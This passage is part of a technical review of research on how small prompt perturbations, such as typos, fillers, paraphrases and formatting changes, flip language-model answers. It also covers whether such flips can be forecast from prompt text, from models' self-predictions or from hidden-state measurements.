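Because models react differently to the same change, a perturbation can alter their ranking. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each test before and after, and a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases. A swap between two closely matched models is enough to count as a change, so the correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative. Without solved examples in the prompt, it was 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and for spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63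 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks. Padding affects some models much more than others, unlike split words, which handicap them all to a similar degree.

Some of the consistent harm from word-level changes may come from lost meaning. Tran had a language model judge whether perturbed texts still meant the same as the originals. It judged that all the formatting and padding changes preserved meaning, but only 74% of the word-level ones did. Romanou and colleagues used a looser criterion, that the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost, and 99.8% of the cases they had judged met it. A misspelt question can meet that criterion and still be harder to read.

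### Which typing error, and where

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of typing error, each in 10% of the words. One replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and the other swapped two adjacent letters. A third treatment inserted fillers such as "um". On the GSM8K word problems, Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 70.6% with replaced letters, 56.9% with swapped letters and 84.0% with fillers. Accuracy fell further as the share of misspelt words grew.

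A misspelling can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas a filler adds familiar tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Zhu and colleagues found that this fragmentation predicts answer flips better than added length does. However, the errors that software makes when it reads scanned text broke up words even more than swapped letters did, but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B much less. On 100 GSM8K problems, the model got 95% right with clean text, 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues think the model has already learned the fragments that scanning errors produce.

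Models differ even in which of the two typing errors does more damage. Averaged over four tests, swapped letters did more damage than wrong keys in all four of the smaller open models, but less in GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the result also depends on the test. Without reasoning, it lost 15 points to swapped letters and 4 to wrong keys on GSM8K, but 7 to swapped letters and 16 to wrong keys on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

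Zhu and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the answer helps, using GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and set high. Wrong keys lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. However, they used only 100 questions per test, so each drop has a sampling error of about two points, and the difference between drops of 9.3 and 14.7 points is suggestive at best. Romanou and colleagues found a slight benefit when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, with the average loss from word-level changes shrinking from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Reasoning did not eliminate the loss in either study.

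In GSM8K, which words had errors mattered more than how many did. When swapped letters or digits affected a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they did not. But swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem and its correct answer. Many of these cases are therefore not flips in the sense used here, because the model may have solved the altered problem correctly. The same flaw probably inflates the measured losses from swaps on mathematical questions generally.

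Zhu and colleagues also used word problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they misspelt the relevant part and by 2.5 points when they misspelt the irrelevant sentence. The kind and amount of misspelling were the same, so a forecaster would have to know which words the question depends on.

### A harmless filler and a harmful banana

The fillers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggest that irrelevant extra words are safe. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Prompt PerturbAItions*. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from three tests and gave the questions to seven models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The word was polite ("kindly"), random ("banana") or an insult of one of three grades.

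Ranking added words by tone, from polite to random to insulting, does not predict how much they lower accuracy. Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, though not significantly in the smallest Llama. In six of the models, random words lowered it more than mild insults did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 45.9% with random words but was 59.6% with mild insults. In four of the seven models, accuracy kept falling as the insults got stronger. Polite words lowered accuracy in five models, and the small gains in the other two were not significant.

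The conflict with the harmless fillers probably comes more from the set-up than from the words. Shimgekar and colleagues allowed the models only one token for the answer, even to mathematical problems, and in the main experiment they put the stray word at the end of the question. When they let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. A tester therefore cannot look up the effect of adding an irrelevant word, because it depends on how the system lets the model reply.

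### Finer kinds of rewording

These categories may be too coarse. "Paraphrase" covers everything from a changed preposition to a restructured sentence, and opposite effects could cancel within it. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) therefore separated 26 types of rewording, applied them to the instructions of 120 tasks, and tested five open models from 2024.

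Some kinds of change did have regular effects on particular kinds of task. Changing the vocabulary improved summarisation by 10.8% and title generation by 7.1% on average. Changing word forms, such as using a different modal verb, improved textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, by 17.5%. Someone who wants to improve a prompt could use these averages to decide what to try first.

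Some of the gains may come from added information rather than different wording. In one of the successful rewordings, "Determine how people feel about this text" became an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The new version lists the permitted answers, which the old one left out, and that very likely helps.

Averages also hide large differences between models. Changing word forms in summarisation instructions raised Command R+'s performance by 23.6% but lowered Llama 3 8B's by 16.4% and Gemma 7B's by 16.1%. A rule about the effect of such changes is therefore of little use to a certifier unless someone has established it for the model the customer uses.

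*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested still narrower types of change, applied to the questions themselves or the short stories that precede them. Each rewording changed only the prepositions, the voice (active or passive), the level of formality or the dialect, or only swapped in synonyms, and the rewordings were filtered for meaning and naturalness. Across nine open models, accuracy averaged over all five types stayed within 1.8% of the original on BBQ, a test of social bias, and within about 2% on MMLU. Individual types changed accuracy more, and in different directions. Llama 3 8B gained 1.9% on BBQ from formal style and lost 1.6% from synonyms.

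The effects also varied by subject. Changing the voice lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B by 7.3% on the BBQ questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. On abstract algebra, it lowered accuracy by nearly 12%. These percentages are relative to the original score, and MMLU has only 100 questions on abstract algebra, so the drop amounts to a handful of answers. The voice changes were also the least reliable category. When Chataigner and colleagues compared their automatic filter with human judgements, only 43% of the voice changes it accepted were valid. Dividing changes into finer types reveals effects that broad averages hide, but each division leaves fewer questions in each group, and the results soon become hard to tell from chance.

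### From an average to one answer

A few kinds of change have fairly regular effects on accuracy over a whole test. Misspelling words in ways that the model has rarely seen lowers accuracy, and more misspellings lower it further. Rewordings written by a language model usually lower it only slightly, although GPT-5 is an exception. These patterns are much less useful for predicting whether a single answer will change. For example, when Salinas and Morstatter added one space at the start of the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy only went from 78.6% to 78.5%, but more than 500 of its 11,000 answers changed, though some of them might have changed on a rerun of the original prompt anyway.

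The variance analysis of Romanou and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much the kind of change could ever explain. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under perturbation $j$, and 0 otherwise. They split the variance of these results into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variation that arises because some questions are harder than others. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation within a question, when the model gets it right under some perturbations and wrong under others. It makes up roughly half of the total in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ also includes any random variation between runs of the same prompt.

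Standard algebra splits the second part again:

$$V_{\text{prompt}} = \text{Var}_j(\bar{Y}_j) + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

where $\bar{Y}_j$ is the accuracy under perturbation $j$. The first term is all that a forecaster can use who knows the average effect of every perturbation and nothing about the question. Suppose a model averages 70%, so that the total variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and half of it, 0.105, lies within questions. If accuracy varies between perturbations with a standard deviation of 7 points, the first term is $0.07^2 = 0.0049$, or less than 5% of the variation within questions. The other 95% depends on which question meets which perturbation, or is noise.

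Knowing the kind of change still helps somewhat when a test mixes very different kinds. With swapped letters, Qwen3.5 9B loses at least 33% of its correct answers on GSM8K. If fillers flip 5% of correct answers and a tester applies each treatment to half of the questions the model gets right, a forecaster that rates every swap riskier than every filler reaches an AUROC of about 0.73. But it scores only 0.5 among the questions with swapped letters, because it gives them all the same risk.

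## Forecasting flips from the text or by asking the model

The average effect of each kind of change does not account for the particular question or wording. A forecaster can account for both by measuring a property of the prompt, training a classifier on past results, or asking a language model what will happen. None of these methods requires access to hidden states, so a customer who rents a model can use most of them.

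### How surprising the prompt is

An early candidate for such a property was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, that is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

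If the model gives every token in the prompt a probability of 1/20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. Calculating perplexity requires the model's probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which some commercial services don't return.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, suggested that a model performs a task better when the instructions resemble text it was trained on. They could not check this by searching the training data, because only 9 of their 108 templates for one task appeared there word for word, so they used low perplexity as a sign of familiarity.

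For each task they wrote a few templates by hand, then expanded them to roughly a hundred or more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and translating them into other languages and back with software. They filled each template with 1,000 inputs, averaged the perplexity, and compared it with the template's accuracy. The table shows the correlations for two large open models of the time. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as perplexity rises, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation.

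| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| General topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical correctness | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Perplexity accounts for 59% of the variation in accuracy (the squared correlation) for AG News on OPT, but less than 10% in eight of the fourteen cases. It still predicted accuracy better than prompt length, whose correlations were weak and almost never significant. In a further task, translating single words, part of the relation came from quotation marks, because templates that put them around the words had both lower perplexity and better results.

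Choosing templates by perplexity brought small gains on average. The three templates with the lowest perplexity beat the hand-written ones by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, but with Bloom on AG News they did 12.5 points worse. OPT and Bloom shared about seven of their ten lowest-perplexity templates but only three of their ten most accurate ones, so perplexity leaves out much of what makes a template suit a particular model.

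Even the correlation of −0.77 applies to a template's average over 1,000 inputs, but forecasting flips requires a prediction for each question.

### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested perplexity and several other predictors on individual requests. They had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each request in a varied set of user requests, then corrected the rewordings by hand. Seven models, all now old, answered all eleven versions of each request. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better.

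The score measures the quality of a reply, so a low score does not necessarily mean the answer flipped. Llama 2 70B scored 54.9% on average with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst. Some of that gap would appear even if wording had no effect, because the highest and lowest of eleven noisy ratings will always differ by chance.

Cao and colleagues found almost no wordings that were bad for every model. A forecaster might have been able to recognise such wordings from the text alone. The three Llama 2 models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models for 13%. If each model's worst wording were picked at random from the eleven, these figures would be 0.8% and 9%.

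They also ranked the eleven wordings by score for each model and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all models rank the wordings alike. They describe the agreement within the Llama and Gemma families as moderate. However, $m$ models with completely random rankings still reach an average $W$ of $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two models. A standard formula removes this effect by converting $W$ into the average correlation between two models' rankings:

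$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

| Models compared | $W$ | $W$ from random rankings | Average correlation $\bar r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| Three sizes of Llama 2 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two sizes of Gemma | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral, about 7B each | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |

After the conversion, the two Gemma models agree no more than unrelated models do. Even within a family, one model's ranking of the wordings helps very little in predicting another's.

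The models also differed in which requests they were sensitive to. Cao and colleagues counted a model as sensitive to a request if its best and worst scores on that request differed by more than a threshold, such as 0.5. For each pair of models, they divided the number of requests both were sensitive to by the number at least one was sensitive to. Across all seven models, this overlap averaged less than 0.2, and it fell as the threshold rose. Some of that fall is expected by chance, because fewer requests pass a higher threshold and rarer events coincide less often. If each model were sensitive to a random 30% of requests, the overlap would be about 0.18.

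A forecaster who knows which model will answer might still do better, so Cao and colleagues tried four ways to find the bad wordings for a given model:

- For each request, they correlated perplexity with the reply's score over the eleven wordings. In the Llama models, about 45% of requests showed little or no correlation, and the rest split almost evenly between positive and negative.
- They repeated this with a measure of familiarity that uses only the least expected tokens of the prompt. The correlations were weak and not significant.
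- They trained a small network on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B to pick the better of two wordings. It was right about half the time, which is what guessing achieves.
- They showed a model two wordings and asked which would help it to give the better reply. Over all pairs, three Llama models and ChatGPT chose correctly 50% to 53% of the time. When the pair consisted of the best and the worst wording, the highest score was 59%, by Llama 2 70B.

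The models also failed to improve the wording of requests. When Llama 2 70B rewrote the requests for its own use, its average score fell from 29.2% to 15.7%.

Perplexity failed here but partly succeeded in the experiments of Gonen and colleagues, and the two results are compatible. Averaging over 1,000 inputs cancels most of the chance variation in single answers, while a correlation over eleven ratings keeps all of it. Random variation in the replies and in the judge's ratings would also lower every other score in the study, since no method can predict it. The results therefore show that these methods failed on single replies, but not how much of the variation was predictable.

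### Whether a given wording will succeed

Factual questions with short answers avoid the noise of a quality rating. Razavi and colleagues built the PromptSET dataset from 11,469 questions in TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, wrote nine rewordings of each question and answered all ten versions. The forecaster predicts whether the answer to a given version will be correct.

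There were three kinds of forecaster. The simplest is to ask a language model whether it can answer the prompt. The second is BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on 70% of the questions to classify prompts as answerable or not. The third is a group of methods from search engine research that predict how good a query's results will be. One of these, BERT-PE, is also trained on examples, while the others only measure how specific the query's words are.

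The study reports accuracy but does not compare it with a constant guess. Its precision and recall figures imply that 45% to 48% of the TriviaQA answers and about 11% of the HotpotQA answers were correct. A forecaster that always predicted "wrong" would be right on the rest. The ranges in the table cover the two sets of answers.

| Forecaster | TriviaQA accuracy | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
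| Llama, asked directly | 47–49% | 17% |
| Mistral, asked directly | 50–52% | 37% |
| Specificity of the words | 48–51% | 53–57% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | – |
| BERT-PE | 65–66% | 71% |
| Always "wrong" | 52–55% | 89% |

(The table omits BERT's result on HotpotQA because the published accuracy, precision and recall contradict one another.)

On TriviaQA, the trained classifiers beat the constant guess by 10 to 14 points. On HotpotQA, every method in the table did worse than the constant guess. That comparison slightly understates the value of BERT-PE, which found 59% of the correctly answered prompts, whereas the constant guess finds none. But only about 22% of the prompts BERT-PE marked as answerable got a correct answer, compared with 11% of all prompts. Llama was very overconfident. The figures imply that it predicted a correct answer for 97% of the TriviaQA prompts and 93% of the HotpotQA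 prompts.

A forecaster can achieve these scores just by recognising hard questions, so they don't measure how well it predicts flips. An experimenter could test that by keeping only the questions the model answered correctly in their original wording and having the classifier predict which of the nine rewordings the model gets wrong.

Razavi and colleagues measured how similar each rewording was to the original by comparing embeddings of the two. The models answered the closer rewordings correctly more often, and the forecasts for those rewordings were also more accurate. They suspect this is because the models had seen the original questions in training. Another possible reason is that the more distant rewordings sometimes ask for something slightly different, as happened when "city" became "geographical location" in the question about the Nile. In either case, similarity may help rank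 a question's rewordings by risk, but Razavi and colleagues do not report how well such a ranking predicts flips.

### Asking the model about its own flips

Zeng and colleagues ask models whether an edit would change their answer, then run both prompts to check. The test cases come from a set of coding problems, a test of social bias, a collection of potentially harmful requests, and the math benchmark GSM8K.

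Most of their 17 edits add instructions or hints, so they are not perturbations in the sense used here. Examples include a claim that the correct answer is 42, a request for an answer in metres instead of dollars, and a requirement for a print statement in the code. The effects of edits with such an obvious purpose should be easier to forecast than those of a changed preposition.

They score the forecasts against a dummy predictor that always gives the more common outcome. If $s$ is the share of correct forecasts and $\pi$ the share of cases in which the answer changed, then

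$$\text{skill} = s - \max(\pi,\, 1-\pi)$$

Subtracting the dummy's score limits even a perfect forecaster's skill to $\min(\pi, 1-\pi)$, which is 0.05 when 5% of answers change and 0.5 when half do. Zeng and colleagues report that some smaller and mid-tier models show more skill on this task than several frontier models. This need not mean that the smaller models forecast better, because the frontier models' answers may change less often, which would lower their maximum skill.

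In a side experiment on question phrasing, six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecast whether an answer would change with an average accuracy of 75.6%. Across phrasings, the average varied only from 74.2% to 77.1%. How good 75.6% is depends on $\pi$, the share of cases in which the answer changed. If that share was a quarter, always forecasting "no change" would have been right 75% of the time.

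The main leaderboard ranks 18 models by their average skill over nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. DeepSeek V3.1 came first with 0.147, and Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.007, slightly worse than the dummy predictors. These averages probably overstate how well the models forecast flips, because much of the total comes from two other tasks, predicting their own output and writing an edit that changes it, for which the dummy's score is set at zero.

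Noise has the opposite effect. Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once for the leaderboard. They set the temperature to zero, but the reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic run at a temperature of 1 regardless. Some of the changes recorded for these models would probably have occurred even with an identical prompt, and the models could not have predicted them.

In one GSM8K problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The edit added a remark that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497 pounds, although the problem implies 498. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that they would ignore the remark and still answer 623, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction, which counted as correct because it changed its answer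 in only three of ten runs.

The forecasts are wrong whether or not 622 is accepted as correct. A strict reader could defend it, since the edited problem contradicts itself. In their explanations, the models worked out which answer was right and assumed they would give it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini noticed the contradiction when they solved the problem, but usually gave the remark precedence.

Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake with code. The edit asked for three extra variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. The model predicted that it would still solve the problem without a loop, as most of its original solutions had, but all five solutions to the edited prompt used one. The extra variables did not require a loop, so reasoning about what the instructions required led to the wrong forecast.

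Another task in the benchmark is closer to choosing between rewordings. The model gets three edits of one prompt and picks the one most likely to change its answer. The same six commercial models scored 92.2%, but ties make this task easy, since every choice counts as correct if none of the three edits changes the answer.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters to forecast better. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote edits meant either to change or to preserve the model's answer, and the researchers tested them by running the model. Opus often misjudged the effect, which is evidence that flips are hard to forecast even for a strong model that designs the edit. The researchers sent failed edits back to Opus for revision, then rewarded the smaller models for each correct forecast.

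Training on a mixture of tasks raised all three models' average skill on the four test collections, which were excluded from training. The method also worked on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Training on a single task often improved skill on the others too, but unevenly. Models trained to imitate correct forecasts, instead of through rewards, did not reliably transfer what they learned.

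Zeng and colleagues had the trained models forecast each other's flip rates to test whether they drew on insight into themselves or on general knowledge of how language models behave. Insight into itself should give a model an advantage in forecasting its own flip rates, and the evidence for such an advantage was mixed. Qwen, the stronger model, could forecast Llama's flip rates better than Llama could, but between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model had an advantage in forecasting its own. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as being the model in question, and they do not claim that training taught the models to introspect. A tester may therefore get better forecasts from a stronger model than from the model under test.

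### Texts that divide human readers

Disagreement between people can also help to identify fragile items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat. The three researchers and 13 language models each labelled the same 100 texts per study, following the same written rules. For most of the models, small changes in the prompt altered the labels significantly more often on texts the researchers had disagreed about.

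The models also disagreed with one another more often on texts that the human coders had labelled differently. If a share $p$ of the models answers yes, two models drawn at random give different labels with probability $2p(1-p)$. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, this probability averaged 7.5% on texts that all three coders had labelled alike and 25.0% on the rest. In the other seven studies, the averages were 8.5% and 23.9%. A tester without human coders can therefore run several models and check the items on which they disagree.

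This seems to conflict with the small overlap of sensitive requests that Cao and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. When a model must apply a category with a vague boundary, borderline texts are hard for everyone. An open-ended request has no such boundary, and a poor reply may reflect a weakness of one model. Human disagreement is also unlikely to help predict flips on questions that have one clear answer. For example, the school mathematics problems that small models failed after a character was renamed were not ambiguous.

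A tester may be able to remove the ambiguity that causes some flips. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions. Errica and colleagues had similar success when they told Llama 3 where dates belong.

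Human disagreement depends on the text and the rules, so it is the same for every rewording of the prompt. A tester can use it to identify borderline speeches that need checking under several wordings, but not to predict which of those wordings are more likely to change the model's answer.

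## Explaining and forecasting flips from inside the model

Anyone with access to a model's weights can read its hidden states and calculate how a small change in a hidden state would affect the answer's score. This information is not available from the prompt's text or the model's own forecasts. The main mathematical account of prompt sensitivity combines these two measurements, and later experiments have tested how well measurements of this kind predict flips.

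### A limit on how far a score can move

Liu and Chu treat the layers above a chosen point as a smooth function from a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ to the log probability of one next token $y$, normally the letter of the correct option. One prompt produces the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_0$, a version with the same meaning produces $\mathbf{h}_1$, and the difference between them is $\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0$.

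A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function near $\mathbf{h}_0$ with a straight-line approximation:

$$\log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_1) - \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{h}$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi$ measures how fast the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The approximation omits terms that grow with the square of $\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$, the length of the difference in hidden states.

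By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Therefore

$$\left|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})\right| \le \left\|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\right\| \cdot \left\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\right\|$$

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the change, as long as the straight-line approximation holds. If the hidden states of two prompts were very close, or if the log probability barely changed with the hidden state, the model would give the answer nearly the same probability under both prompts.

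Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven small models of up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They used twelve templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but too little to compensate, so the limit rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't group equivalent prompts this way.

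That comparison is less reliable than it looks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means the language model's vectors were not scaled this way. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so part of the growth in distance may come from the vectors' increasing length.

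*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) also suggests that equivalent prompts have a good deal in common. It fits a transformation that turns Llama 3 8B's hidden states under a prompt asking for a text's topic into those under a prompt asking for its emotion. The same transformation worked across most layers for three rewordings of the emotion prompt. In a model that reads both images and text, the rewordings were closest to the original wording in the deeper layers.

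Liu and Chu tested whether the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts causes the difference in output. They ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the other prompt's, and then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probability of the correct answer normally differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced this difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The other models showed the same pattern.

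The test confirms that the hidden state carries the effect of the wording, as expected under almost any account. Overwriting the state later leaves less of the first prompt's own processing to influence the answer. The remaining 0.73 must come from other positions in the text, because overwriting every position would have made the outputs identical.

Liu and Chu also compare their limit with PromptSensiScore, a measure of sensitivity introduced in *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). For a single question, the score is the share of prompt pairs where the model is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to be more sensitive by this measure. But each family has only two or three models. Each model contributes a single point to the comparison, so the result doesn't show which questions are fragile.

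The distances do agree with some of the earlier findings on kinds of change. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden states farthest, stray spaces and punctuation less, and synonyms least. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether replacing words or shifting token positions moves the hidden states farther.

### Distance without direction

Whether an answer flips depends on the margin, which compares two scores, while Liu and Chu follow the probability of one token. The same expansion can be applied to the margin $m$. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the margin and $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{g}$ and $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, then

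$$\Delta m \approx \mathbf{g}^{\top}\Delta\mathbf{h} = \|\mathbf{g}\| \cdot \|\Delta\mathbf{h}\| \cdot \cos\theta$$

Suppose the margin is 1, the gradient has length 0.5 and the hidden state moves by 4. The margin then changes by $2\cos\theta$, to anywhere between −1 and 3. The answer flips only if $\cos\theta$ is below −0.5, so the angle between the gradient and the movement must be more than 120 degrees. A rewording with $\cos\theta = -0.8$ lowers the margin to −0.6 and flips the answer, while one with $\cos\theta = 0.8$ raises it to 2.6 and makes the answer harder to flip, even though the limit on the size of the change is 2 for both.

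A limit smaller than the margin would still be useful, because it would rule out a flip wherever the approximation is accurate. With a larger limit, the answer could either flip or stay the same.

Direction matters even more in a real model, whose hidden states contain thousands of numbers. In three dimensions, a quarter of directions have $\cos\theta$ below −0.5. In 3,000 dimensions, $\cos\theta$ for a random direction is typically about 0.02 above or below zero, and a value of −0.5 practically never occurs. If rewordings moved hidden states in random directions, the model in the example would almost never change its answer.

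Hu and colleagues showed that the direction of a change to the hidden state matters in Qwen3-32B. They took 72 rewritten questions that the model got wrong after answering the originals correctly. At layer 54 of 64, they moved the hidden state at the last token halfway back towards its value for the original question, which restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases. Moving it just as far in random directions restored the correct answer in only 2.8%.

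### Explaining a flip by combinations of words

A different account works with the words of the question instead of distances between hidden states. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. The score is $v = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. They mask some of the words, record the new score, and repeat this for every possible selection. The contribution of a set of words $S$, which they call an interaction, is

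$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

where $v(x_{S'})$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible. For the two words "green" and "hand", this is the score with both words visible, minus the score with each word alone, plus the score with neither. It measures what the pair adds beyond its separate words, such as the sense of "beginner" in "He is a green hand".

The template stays unmasked, so the interactions can be compared across two templates. In one example, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its answer from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so this combination no longer supported the correct answer.

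Such an analysis can describe a flip in detail, but the changes it detects are also too common without a flip to serve as a warning. Among the interactions large enough to matter, Qin and colleagues found that about half reversed sign when the answer changed between two templates, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, so a model can apparently reach the same answer through quite different contributions.

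Qin and colleagues applied the method to 50 open models, using templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. The interactions among words were more stable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, and adding a solved example to the prompt also helped. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were less stable than models that use all their parts for every token. The gains in stability came mainly from interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words stayed unstable.

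Some of the instability of large combinations may come from the formula, which adds and subtracts $2^k$ scores to compute an interaction among $k$ words. If a new template shifts each score independently by a similar amount, the interaction typically shifts $2^{k/2}$ times as much, or 2 times for two words and 16 times for eight. The formula also guarantees that the interactions add up exactly to the score, whatever function produced it, so the exact fit is not evidence that the model uses these combinations. Better evidence is that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions alone nearly reproduce the scores.

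The method also takes a lot of computation. The question about eggs has 13 words including its options, which makes 8,192 masked versions under each template. This is impractical for predicting a single answer, which one ordinary run would reveal.

Other researchers have looked for where in the model a flip arises. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) applies the model's output layer to the hidden state at every layer, which shows how the preference between two answers develops. For one question whose answer is "Greek", two paraphrases led the model to answer "film" and "English". The preference for "Greek" grew in the later layers with the original wording, but those layers shifted towards the wrong answer with both paraphrases. If most flips develop this late, measurements from the middle layers may miss them.

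*PSF-Med* (2026) examines 158 flips by MedGemma 4B, a medical model that reads images, on questions about chest X-rays. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into separate features, to compare the features for each original question and its paraphrase. One feature was repeatedly among those that changed most. In a question about fluid around the lungs, it was almost inactive for the original wording and highly active for the paraphrase. Because all 158 cases are flips, we can't tell from them how often this feature changes when the answer stays the same, which a forecaster would need to know.

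### Confidence as a sign of fragility

A simpler prediction of the margin account is that answers given with little confidence should change more often. Zhuo and colleagues tested this in 2024 with three open models, twelve templates and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's top choice, averaged over the templates, and sorted the questions into four groups by how sensitive they were to the template. InternLM2 20B had an average confidence of 0.88 on the least sensitive questions and between 0.53 and 0.60 on the other three groups. The gap was smaller for Mistral 7B, which averaged 0.85 on the least sensitive questions and between 0.78 and 0.80 on the others.

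Each question in the least sensitive group kept the same result under all twelve templates, because a single exception gives a score of 0.17, above the group's limit of 0.15. Confidence therefore separated questions whose result changed from those whose result never did. It varied little among the three groups of changing questions, so it was a poor guide to how often the result changed. Confidence and sensitivity were measured on the same twelve prompts, so this correlation does not yet show that confidence can forecast changes.

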